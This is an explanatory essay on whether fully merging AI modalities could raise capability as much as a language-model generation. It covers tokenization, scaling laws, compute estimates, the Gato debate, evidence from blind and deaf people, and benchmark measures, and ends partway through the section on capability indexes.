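# Could merging AI modalities into one system raise capability as much as a new generation of language models?

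## Modalities, training compute and model generations

Multimodal AI systems take in or produce more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound, video or robot movements. Some forecasters expect that fully combining all of these in one system would raise its capability about as much as moving up one generation of language models, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Experiments and released products already provide evidence on parts of this prediction.

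An assistant that helps someone repair a washing machine has to watch the drum through a phone camera, pick out the grinding of a worn bearing from the background noise, find the right page of the manual, and tell the person what to unscrew while keeping track of their hands. A developer could build it from separate programs that pass written notes to one another. But if the sound program's note reads "mechanical noise", the language model that plans the repair can't distinguish a worn bearing from a loose coin. *Rho-1* (2026), the AI company Reka's announcement of a model that handles text, images, video and robot actions in one network, similarly says that each handoff between programs adds delay and that each specialist program receives only a narrow request without the full context. Reka sells the alternative, so its claims don't settle how much these problems matter.

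Systems that accept all the inputs in this example already exist. In November 2026 the Russian bank Sber released GigaChat Omni, which accepts a video, a photograph, a voice recording and a document in a single message. The technology site iXBT reports in *«ГигаЧат» научился видеть, слышать и понимать видео одновременно* (2026) that the model works on the original files, without first turning sound into text or pictures into descriptions, and takes background noises into account. It is still unclear how much better such a system does than good separate ones across the whole range of work that people want from AI.

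### How pictures and sounds become tokens

A modality is a form of data that a system takes in or produces. A repair manual for a bearing, a photograph of the bearing and a recording of its noise have the same subject but belong to three modalities. Robot actions are also a modality, because a network can output a list of joint movements as data.

Most of these systems use a transformer, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer takes in a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) and repeatedly updates each one using the others, a step that researchers call attention. The vectors don't have to stand for words. In Scientific American's *The Latest AI Chatbots Can Handle Text, Images and Sound. Here’s How*, the computer scientist Ruslan Salakhutdinov explains that combining models means converting their different inputs into the same type of vector data.

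A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, and training adjusts these vectors along with the rest of the network.

Images have no words to split. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each image into square patches and treated every patch as a token. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, cut into patches P pixels on a side, gives

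N = HW / P²

tokens. A 224 × 224 image in 14 × 14 patches therefore makes 16 rows of 16, or 256 tokens. Each patch holds 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels in three colours), and the network multiplies them by a learned matrix to get a vector of the width it uses everywhere else. It then adds a second learned vector that marks the position of the patch.

Dividing an image into patches reduces the amount of computation. Attention compares every token with every other, so if each of the 50,176 pixels were its own token, one image would need about 2.5 billion comparisons at every step. With 256 patches it needs about 65,000. Using patches reduces precision somewhat, because the network has to recover fine detail from inside each patch. Halving the side of the patches multiplies the number of comparisons by sixteen.

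Transformers were not an obvious fit for images, because they had almost none of the assumptions about pictures that were built into the image networks of the time, such as that neighbouring pixels belong together. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained theirs on 1.3 million images, it scored a few percentage points below conventional networks of similar size. With 303 million images, it matched or beat the best conventional networks on most tests. Its training took about a fifth of the processor time used by the strongest rival on ImageNet, a standard test of naming what is in a picture. Enough data made up for the missing assumptions, which is a large part of why one design for every modality looks feasible.

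Video takes many tokens to represent because it is a series of images. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) sampled videos at one frame per second and shrank each frame to 224 × 224 pixels. At 256 tokens a frame, a minute of video comes to 15,360 tokens, about as many as 11,000 words of English. By default, each frame first passed through an encoder, a separately pretrained network that turns an image into vectors richer in meaning than raw pixels. One version of the model skipped the encoder and took image patches directly. Actions were easier to handle, and the team wrote them out as text.

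Sound begins as a series of air-pressure readings, typically 16,000 or more per second for speech. An encoder condenses each small fraction of a second into one vector. Some systems then replace each vector with the nearest entry in a learned inventory of sounds, so that a model can predict the next sound just as it predicts the next word. GigaChat Omni has a separate audio model, GigaAM, to encode sound, and a module that compresses video frames so that long recordings fit in the model's input.

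Even when images and text are both represented as vectors in a common format, the vectors for a photograph of a bearing are unrelated to the vector for the word "bearing" until training connects them. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) made this connection by training a system called CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text, to match images with their captions. Each batch contains 32,768 images and their captions, which allow more than a billion possible pairings, and each training step makes the vectors of the true pairs more alike and those of the false pairs less alike. After training on 400 million pairs, CLIP could name the contents of ImageNet pictures as accurately as ResNet-50, a well-known earlier network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.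 Language plainly helped vision here, but it is much less clear whether vision helps language to a similar degree, and much of the forecast depends on that.

### Pretraining and its cost

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a language model. The model receives an enormous body of text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The loss measures how badly it did. For a text of n tokens it is

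L = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Perplexity is the exponential of this number, e to the power L. If a model gives the right token a probability of one quarter every time, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing blindly among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, but no model can get down to a perplexity of 1 on real text, because people do not write predictably enough.

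Perplexity suits text better than other modalities. Tong and colleagues trained their model to produce images by giving it a noisy version of an image's vectors and having it predict the direction from the noise back to the clean image, rather than choose from a vocabulary. The image loss was the squared error of that prediction, and they added it to the text loss with three times the weight. The sum is useful for training but means little as a measure of capability, because its size depends on the weights the researchers chose. A loss labelled "vision" may also partly measure language. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026), the vision and audio losses include the text tokens in the vision and audio test data. So no single number yet measures a merged system the way perplexity measures a language model.

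During training, an algorithm nudges the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, in whatever direction lowers the loss. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this takes, and a rule of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues gives it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N now stands for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens. Running the network on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how every parameter ought to change takes about four more. A network of 1.5 billion parameters that trains on a trillion tokens thus uses about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. The rule ignores the part of the cost of attention that grows with the length of the sequence, which is harmless for short texts and less so for long videos.

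The rule also assumes that every parameter is used for every token. This is not true of a mixture of experts, a network in which a small learned router sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The formula then takes the number of parameters active per token, while memory use depends on the total number. The default model of Tong and colleagues is a simple example without a learned router. It has one set of sub-networks for text tokens and another for image tokens, so 1.5 billion of its 2.3 billion parameters are active for any one token.

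Mixtures of experts are attractive for merged systems. The 2022 essay *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* argued that running exactly the same weights over raw video frames and Python code could hardly be useful, and predicted that models spanning many tasks would make mixtures of experts worthwhile. A later note in the essay adds that the kind that caught on, with many small experts around an always-active core, barely resembles the designs of 2021.

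### Scaling laws and generations

A scaling law describes how the loss falls as a model gets more parameters, more data or more compute. Usually, each multiplication by the same factor lowers the loss by about the same proportion. In the fit that Kaplan and colleagues made for compute, a tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and lowering it by another 11 percent requires another tenfold increase. The pattern held in their data over eight orders of magnitude of compute, although their largest models, at 1.5 billion parameters, were small by the standards of a few years later.

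It cannot continue down to zero. A formula that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022, which *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) applies to models of spoken language, has three parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the lowest loss any model can reach, set by the unpredictability of the data itself. The second part shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grows, so a developer who increases only one of them soon gets little improvement for the money. Researchers find A, B, E and the exponents by fitting the curve to many training runs, and the values differ from one setting to another. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats scaling laws as local empirical rules, not theorems.

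*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) traces the extension of these laws to images, video and multimodal tasks back to 2020, so the regularity is not limited to text. The newest work fits one law to several modalities at once. For *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, researchers trained mixture-of-experts models of six sizes, up to 8.3 billion total parameters, on text alone, on pairs of modalities, and on text, vision and audio together, to separate the help that one modality gives another from the harm. Researchers can also use such curves to estimate how much extra compute would have produced the same drop in loss as any other change.

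Scaling laws don't specify which abilities come with a lower loss, and people usually have those abilities in mind when they speak of a generation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recounts the sequence in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-2 was arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. GPT-4 could make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Each step relied on very roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute, together with better methods. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

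Not everyone recognised GPT-3 as a new generation when it arrived. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the consensus in May 2020 was that a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 had made only moderate gains on benchmarks. Half a year later, samples of its writing had won most people over. The essay's author was an early believer in scaling, so the account may be partial, but it is a reason not to judge a merged system by its first test scores.

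After pretraining, the models people use also go through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, even though it is where models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning also greatly increases what a model can do without changing its perplexity. "As much as a generation" can therefore refer to the pretrained model or to the finished assistant, and merging modalities might improve one much more than the other.

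Calendar time doesn't define a generation well either. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from 13 of OpenAI's models that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A year now brings much more progress than a year did in 2023, which is a good reason to keep an old and well-documented step, GPT-3 to GPT-4, as the yardstick.

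### Separate systems come together

Over the same years the modalities moved closer together, in roughly this order:

- 2021: CLIP scores how well a caption fits a picture, but can write no captions and draw no pictures.
- 2022–23: Language models gain image input, in research systems such as DeepMind's Flamingo and then, as Scientific American reported, in ChatGPT and Google's Bard.
- 2024–25: Speech and image output join text in the same model with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Google's Nano Banana brings image generation to Gemini.
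- 2026: Any-input models arrive, among them Gemini Omni, which Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* describes as taking any mix of text, images, audio and video, with video as its first output.

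## The argument for a large jump, premise by premise

The forecast goes well beyond any-input models such as Gemini Omni. People mostly put it forward in pieces, in interviews and forum posts, and together the pieces make an argument with six premises:

1. Capable systems exist for each modality.
2. These systems lose information when they exchange only text or captions, and the loss limits what the whole can do.
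3. Processing the modalities together removes that limit and also teaches things that no single modality teaches.
4. The benefit reaches general reasoning, including tasks that don't use the added modality.
5. The benefit is as large as a model generation.
6. The main thing missing is processing power.

The conclusion is that integration is the next major step in AI capability.

Few people dispute the first premise for text, images and speech, although robot control lags behind. The second has some mathematical support. Suppose a vision program describes an image in a 50-token caption, and a language model works only from that caption. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits, so the caption carries at most about 780 bits. A 224 × 224 colour image, at one byte per colour, takes up about 1.2 million bits. No later processing of the caption can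 recover what it left out, a result called the data processing inequality.

Most of those 1.2 million bits are irrelevant to any given question, though. If someone wants to know whether a washing machine's drum is full of water, a five-word caption is enough. So the premise matters only when the important detail is hard to anticipate or hard to put into words, and such cases are rarer when the language model can send follow-up questions to the vision program.

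The third premise contains two claims, and one could be true without the other. A shared network might avoid the loss at the handoff and still learn nothing new. To see what new thing there is to learn, let X be the pictures in a collection of videos and Y their soundtracks. Two separate models, however large, can't get their combined loss below H(X) + H(Y), the unpredictability of the pictures plus that of the sound. A joint model can get down to H(X, Y), and the difference

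I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

is the mutual information, or how much the pictures reveal about the sound and the other way round. A drum that wobbles in time with a grinding noise adds to it. This part of the loss stays out of reach for the separate models at any scale, because neither of them ever receives both streams.

The fourth premise doesn't follow from the formula. A model that has learned how a wobbling drum sounds may diagnose washing machines better and read contracts no better than before. For integration to resemble the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the model would have to read contracts better too. Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, told IEEE Spectrum around the launch of GPT-4 that multimodality could be an important step towards more generally capable AI, partly because training can benefit from several modalities. The computer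 scientist Douwe Kiela made a narrower claim in Scientific American, where he compared tight coupling to grafting part of one tree onto another. Engineers join pieces of different networks and retrain the result on mixed data, which takes more resources than linking separate programs but can give a more capable system. Neither of them estimated the size of the gain, which is the subject of the fifth premise.

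### Three versions of the argument

People who expect a jump from integration can mean quite different things by it. In the breadth version, one system does more kinds of task. In the release version, language models already have the intelligence, and narrow inputs hold it back. The learning version is the most ambitious, since it expects new kinds of data to build problem-solving ability that text does not build. They lean on the premises differently:

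| Premise | Breadth | Release | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable separate systems | Needed | Needed | Not needed if the raw data exist |
| 2. Loss through text and captions | Not needed | Needed | Needed to explain why existing systems show no jump |
| 3. Joint processing | One network only has to hold all the tasks | Has to remove the limit | Has to teach something new |
| 4. Benefit to general reasoning | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
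| 5. As large as a generation | Only if the range of tasks is the measure | Only if usefulness is the measure | Needed |
| 6. Processing power is what's missing | Needed | Partly, since memory matters too | Needed |

The versions also imply different results on a text-only test. If the learning version is right, a model trained on video and sound as well as text should do better on written logic puzzles than an equally expensive model trained on text alone. If the release version is right, the two models should do equally well on the puzzles, but the first should do much better on tasks like the washing-machine repair. The breadth version is compatible with a gain, no difference or even a small loss on the puzzles. An advocate of the release version therefore can't use it to predict a generational jump in reasoning.

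### Gato and the arrow test

In May 2022, DeepMind announced its network Gato, the best-known early example of breadth. *A Generalist Agent* describes how Gato uses the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It outputs text, button presses or joint torques depending on the context.

Gato represented text with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and took in images as patches. It rounded continuous quantities, such as joint angles and torques, to one of 1,024 levels, each with its own token. The network moved an arm the same way it wrote a word, by predicting the next token in a sequence. It was never trained to predict images, so it could caption pictures but not draw them.

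*One Model, Hundreds of Tasks* reported that Gato, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, performed 604 tasks. On more than 450 of them, it scored at least halfway between random behaviour and an expert. For most of the games and control tasks, the "expert" was another neural network trained on that one task, and Gato learned by imitating the recorded behaviour of such networks.

Gato was also a small model for its time. The team chose the size so that the network could respond fast enough to control a robot. When one network does everything, the task that needs the fastest response limits the size of the model for all the others. Gato trained on roughly 500 billion tokens, which by the rule C ≈ 6ND comes to about 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a little over one percent of GPT-3's training compute. By that measure it was about a generation behind GPT-3, which was two years older, so its weak chat and clumsy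 captions were no surprise.

Enthusiasts nevertheless had a reasonable case. A few years earlier, researchers who trained one network on several Atari games at once found that the games interfered with each other, and they needed special techniques to get even mediocre play. Gato worked with a standard transformer, even though it mixed Atari with robotics, captions and ordinary text. Nando de Freitas, one of its creators, concluded that it was now "all about scale", which is the sixth premise stated without qualification. *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks* also gives a rebuttal by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the idea that larger networks are enough.

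In the forum discussion of the paper, Rohin Shah, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind but not on Gato, raised a more useful objection. He was not impressed by a system that combines many tasks in one agent and does worse at most of them, without being better at any new task that earlier systems couldn't do. He pointed out that in a network of this size, a separate tenth of the parameters could serve each domain. A hundred million parameters are plenty for tasks of this kind, and robotics often used far fewer. In that case the merged agent would be several specialist models stored in one network.

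Shah also said it would count as progress if someone could draw an arrow on an image to show a robot what to do, and the robot did it. Probably no specialist system of the time could have done this, because the robot has to interpret the arrow as an instruction, then connect it to the objects in the picture and to the movement of its own arm. Robots trained on sketched paths had at least partly met this test by the end of 2023. It is a good test because it measures an ability that the separate systems lack. A count of tasks doesn't measure that, since 604 specialist systems with a menu for choosing among them would get the same count.

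Another commenter was harsher, arguing that Gato was no more of a generalist than a cloud folder holding all the specialist networks and a short script to pick the right one. The Gato paper's experiments on transfer gave mostly negative results, and the network did better on control tasks when the researchers left out the text and images. Anyone who wanted a new skill could further train the closest specialist for less money.

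There are two decent replies. The first is that much of the training data, namely the photographs and text, didn't come from specialist agents, and even for control tasks the original networks may be lost, secret or too expensive to run. The second is that Gato may have been too small for transfer to appear. Much the same debate took place in the comments on *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato*, an explainer for non-specialists, where the reply to the complaint that Gato didn't beat specialists was that only its behaviour at larger scale mattered. That is a fair answer, but it makes Gato a reason to run a bigger experiment rather than evidence for a jump. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on robots and simulated agents, similarly reported that Gato did not fully benefit from its shared framework and that its creators hypothesised that enough scale would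 change this.

Later agents weakened the first half of Shah's complaint, that the merged system is worse at most tasks. *Takeaways from DeepMind's RoboCat Paper* (2023) describes a network that controls robot arms of different designs by predicting one token for each direction in which an arm can move. Training on the different arms together helped somewhat, but this lends little support to the third premise because the arms all belong to a single modality. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes one agent trained for manipulation, navigation, video games and the control of computer interfaces. It outperformed or came close to specialist systems. On a task where a simulated robot picks up objects in unfamiliar homes, it succeeded 83 percent of the time, more often than a specialist that had access to the simulator's exact record of where everything was.

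That result is much better than Gato's, but it is a weaker test of merging than it looks. The agent started from a large pretrained model that already handled text and images, and some of its advantage over the specialists presumably came from that earlier training, which the specialists lacked.

Shah never opposed integration itself. Shah (2019) had summarised the researcher Eric Drexler's case, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, that AI will develop as a large collection of specialised services. *Reframing Superintelligence* compares this to the division of labour among people. Different tasks suit different services, so a single agent with every ability would not be competitive. Shah disagreed in part, because in vision and language, deep learning systems trained as a whole, from raw input to final output, had beaten systems that engineers assembled from parts, once such training was possible.

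In later comments Shah made this more precise. For each task there is some amount of data, model size and compute above which the integrated system wins, and harder tasks have higher thresholds. As all three grow, integrated systems take over one task after another, while people find still harder things to do with assembled ones. This supports the sixth premise more than the objection to Gato suggests, since more processing power does favour merging. But it implies gradual replacement rather than a single jump, with systems made of parts still doing the most difficult work at any given time. In the same discussion, Shah agreed that Socratic Models, a project that connected specialised models through text, was a better example of progress than Gato.

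### The dark room

The release version of the argument requires no new learning. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stated it in a 2026 forum comment. The user thought that the best language models mostly met the bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI), except that they lacked real multimodality and could process only a limited amount of text at once. In the user's view, these two gaps explained most of the models' failings.

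The commenter asks the reader to imagine sitting in a dark room and helping someone with a complicated problem. You communicate by text, apart from an occasional screenshot or photo. Every hour or so, you lose your memory of the problem and have to continue from a rough summary. Anyone would make strange mistakes under these conditions, and those mistakes would not be evidence of low intelligence. The commenter called the unused ability an "intelligence overhang", meaning intelligence that already exists but lacks access to the world, and added that sight is not necessary for general intelligence.

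*AGI is Here*, which discusses Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, takes nearly the same position. It says that these models can plainly think, plan and pursue goals, and it attributes their inability to make a peanut butter sandwich to a limitation of the harness, the software that connects a model to the outside world.

The thought experiment is often a convincing explanation of why a model fails at a particular job. A model given three screenshots from a ten-minute screen recording will miss whatever happened between them, and no amount of reasoning will recover it. The thought experiment is weaker support for a large jump from integration, partly because it combines two handicaps, darkness and forgetting. A helper who forgets everything each hour would struggle even in a bright room with a full view of the problem. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the trouble comes from the dark,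 and better memory alone might release most of the overhang.

The person in the room also differs from the model. The person spent decades seeing and handling things before the light went out, so when it comes back on, they know what to do with what they see. A language model that receives a live video feed for the first time has no such experience. Connecting it to two robot hands wouldn't teach it how hard to press a knife into soft bread to make the sandwich. Somebody has to train the model on movement and touch, which turns the release version into the learning version, or at least into a modest form of it in which the new training helps only with the new tasks.

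A reply to the dark-room comment attributed the bottleneck to training instead. It argued that models get general but moderate ability from pretraining and much stronger but narrow skills from reinforcement learning, with gaps between those skills that remain until developers change the training data to fill them. If so, a wider view of the world would leave many failures in place, because a model would still be mediocre at any kind of work it had never practised.

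### Eyes without intelligence

*Gemini will bring the next big timeline update*, a 2023 forum post, makes the case for the learning version. It starts from AI researcher Yann LeCun's complaint that GPT-4 could not picture how interlocking gears turn. LeCun took this as a sign that AGI was far off, but the post argues it was a sign that nobody had trained GPT-4 on video.

The argument begins with the premise that intelligence seems to emerge when a network learns to solve an enormous number of tiny problems, and that text is full of useful ones. Attaching an image encoder like CLIP to a finished language model gives it no new problems of this kind. The model gets only what the encoder passes on, and CLIP can represent only what people commonly mention in captions. So the attachment and a little further training let the model take in images but do not make it more intelligent. By contrast,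 training one network on all the raw data from beginning to end would force it to develop new circuits (groups of connections that carry out a particular computation) to predict pictures and sounds, and the result would be visual understanding.

In some designs, adding vision cannot improve a language model's ability on pure text. DeepMind's Flamingo, for example, kept the language model's own weights frozen and trained only new layers to bring in information from images. When developers also train the language model's weights on images and text together, its ability on text might improve, but only measurement can show whether it does.

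The claim about captions is roughly right but too strong. Systems with an attached encoder usually pass the language model a set of vectors, which can hold much more information than a sentence. Captions are used only in training CLIP, which rewards the encoder for keeping any detail that helps pick the right caption out of a huge batch. Those details can be quite fine, though the exact angle of a gear's teeth almost never helps. One reader of the post also pointed to work by Goh and colleagues, who found units inside CLIP, including one for Spider-Man, that respond to the same subject in a photograph, a drawing and an image of its written name. An encoder with something like an idea of Spider-Man, independent of how he appears, does a bit more than register what an image looks like.

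The hard question is whether circuits learned from video would be useful outside video. Predicting the next frame of a film of a gearbox requires a network to work out which way each wheel turns. But people have also written down the principle that neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, and a model that learned it from text can conclude that a ring of seven meshed gears won't move, since seven is odd. For this puzzle, text already contains what the video would teach, in a much shorter form. Video has more to offer where nobody has stated the principle, as with the way a wet towel folds, but it's hard to say how knowing this would improve a legal argument or a proof. The post doesn't explain how. It relies on the analogy with text, where learning to predict words produced abilities that nobody had specifically trained.

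Another reply is that the knowledge may not need to be in the network. A language model can call an image or video generator to simulate a scene, then interpret the result, which gives it access to visual knowledge without visual training of its own. This works only to the extent that the language model can specify the right simulation and recognise what matters in it, so information can still be lost between the two systems, though at a different point.

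To its credit, the post lists ways it could be wrong. The author thought that if the AI boom fizzled out, the likely reasons would be that multimodality brings little benefit, that nobody works out how to do it properly, or that doing it properly takes too much compute. The author expected much of the answer to come from Gemini, which Google was then developing. Gemini was about level with GPT-4 when it came out that December. The post calls Gato "mildly convincing", which seems about right, and does not estimate how large the gain should be.

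### What a missing sense costs people

Premise 4, that the benefit reaches general reasoning, can also be tested by looking at people who have lacked a modality since birth. People born blind reason no worse than sighted people, and some become lawyers, programmers and mathematicians. If sight taught a learner something essential about reasoning in general, we would expect them to reason worse.

The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman followed a blind girl called Kelli for their book *Language and Experience* (1985). Kelli learned to talk on much the same schedule as sighted children, and she gave sensible meanings even to words about vision. When the researchers asked her to look up, she kept her head still and raised her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children turned their faces upwards. When they told her she could touch an object but not look at it, she tapped it, and once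 they let her look, she explored it all over with her fingers. Marina Bedny and colleagues reported in 2019 that adults blind from birth judge the similarities among verbs such as "peek", "stare" and "sparkle" very much as sighted people do.

Blindness does cause some specific deficits. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny (2019) asked blind and sighted adults to sort animals by appearance. The two groups agreed fairly well about shape and size and disagreed most about colour. Monica Gori and colleagues (2014) played people three sounds from different positions and asked whether the second was closer to the first or to the third. People who had been blind from birth were much worse at this, although they could locate sounds well enough in simpler tests. Sight apparently helps to calibrate a person's sense of space even when the task involves only hearing. This is a case of one modality improving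 another, but the improvement is confined to spatial judgement.

Research on deafness suggests that some channels matter more than others. Brenda Schick and colleagues (2007) tested whether deaf children understood that other people can hold false beliefs. Deaf children with deaf parents, who had used sign language from the start, did as well as hearing children. Deaf children with hearing parents often get a full language late, and those in the study were clearly behind, even on versions of the test that required little language. Both groups were deaf, so late access to language explains why the second group fell behind in reasoning about other minds, and a text model has plenty of language.

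An advocate of the learning version can reply that a blind person differs from a language model in important ways. Blind children can touch things and move around. Kelli learned about shape, weight and distance by handling objects and walking around rooms, so she had much of the experience that the new modalities are supposed to provide. Her brain had also evolved over hundreds of millions of years in animals that had to move through space, so some of what sight would teach may be innate. Nobody can observe a person who has had only text. Even Helen Keller, who lost both sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language through her hand.

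This reply is a good one, and it limits what research on blindness can show. That research is about people who lack one sense but have several others, while the forecast is about adding senses to a model that began with text, where the first addition could matter far more than the fourth.

The reply also creates a problem for the forecast, because it gives two explanations of why blind people reason so well, and they have different implications for training on more modalities. People learn to reason from far fewer words than a language model needs, perhaps by a factor of ten thousand or more, so something else must make up the difference. Kelli's progress makes it unlikely that sight is the main part of it, which weakens a forecast that relies so heavily on images and video. If touch and movement are responsible, robot data could be very useful, but it is the scarcest kind. If the evolved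 brain is responsible, adding cameras and microphones won't provide what language models lack.

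## Measuring a gain against a model generation

To check whether merging modalities is worth a model generation, we first need to decide how big a generation is. Training compute is a reasonable measure for the early GPT models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule C ≈ 6ND puts its training compute at 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but the research organisation Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵. The figure for GPT-2 is less certain. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* compares a run of 10²⁷ FLOP to a million repeats of GPT-2's training, which implies 10²¹, and other estimates are up to four times higher.

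| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1–4 × 10²¹ | |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.15 × 10²³ | roughly 80–300 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | about 64 |

These multiples understate each step because methods also improved. Epoch AI compared 231 language models and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 27 months later, in August 2022. At that rate, the methods of 2020 needed about ten times as much compute as those of 2022 to reach the same performance (2^(27/8) ≈ 10). Matching GPT-4 with GPT-3's methods would therefore have taken about 640 times GPT-3's compute (64 × 10), or between about 250 and 2,700 times across the plausible range of halving times.

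So to match the full step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, merging modalities would have to raise capability as much as a several-hundredfold increase in compute. A gain equivalent to a hundredfold increase would match only the part of that step that came from using more compute.

### Generations since GPT-4

GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining under the old pattern. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, in February 2025, and many users found it disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5 followed that summer and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

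A shortage of chips was part of the reason. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 graphics processors at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, probably for months. The company also needed those processors to serve its users and run experiments. Researchers had meanwhile found ways to improve models with less computing power, above all reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

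Even without a shortage, a hundredfold rise in compute would take a little over three years at the pace Epoch AI found for notable models, whose compute grew about 4.1 times a year from 2010 to May 2024. Companies release models far more often than that. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Anthropic's Jared Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used much less. Those models used at most five times GPT-4's compute, and they are better than GPT-4 at almost everything.

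Estimates for individual models are also rough. Epoch AI gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.4 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both with low precision, and labels its figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4 speculative. We can therefore infer little about compute from a new version number, and a comparison has to rely on what the models can do.

### Loss, benchmark indexes and task length

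The three measures in common use rank the same models differently. The table combines pretraining losses that OpenAI published as log-perplexity; index scores and further losses from Kaplan; and task lengths from the evaluation group METR, as reported in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
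| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | – | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | – | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | – |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | – |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | – |

GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, because OpenAI made o1 by adding reinforcement learning to a similar pretrained model. Yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores below both o1 and o3, so loss alone doesn't identify the most capable model.

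Loss has other limits as a yardstick. OpenAI measures it on its own code, and did not report GPT-2 or GPT-3, since predicting code is a poor test of models that saw so little of it. The published curve therefore can't give the size of the very step that people usually cite, GPT-3 to GPT-4. Comparisons between companies need care too, because a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model fewer and harder predictions. Microsoft could place its MAI-2 model next to OpenAI's, at 0.819, only because it used OpenAI's tokenizer and test data, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The usual remedy is to report bits per byte,

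b = (L × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2),

which charges every model for the same text however its tokenizer divides it. With a loss of 0.9 and four bytes to a token, that comes to about 0.32 bits per byte. This works for the text half of a merged system, and leaves its images and sounds unmeasured.

A benchmark index measures finished assistants, so it registers reinforcement learning. It also deals with the problem that single benchmarks lose their value within one to three years, as the best models reach the top of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built from nearly 40 benchmarks, gives each model an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s. It fits all these numbers together so that the expected score is

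1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − d))).

Benchmarks of different difficulty overlap enough to compare models that were never given the same tests. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini scored 78 percent on a mock school mathematics contest and 19 percent on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. The smaller GPT-5 nano scored 8 percent on FrontierMath. The fit uses the contest to compare GPT-5 mini with weaker models and FrontierMath to compare it with stronger ones.

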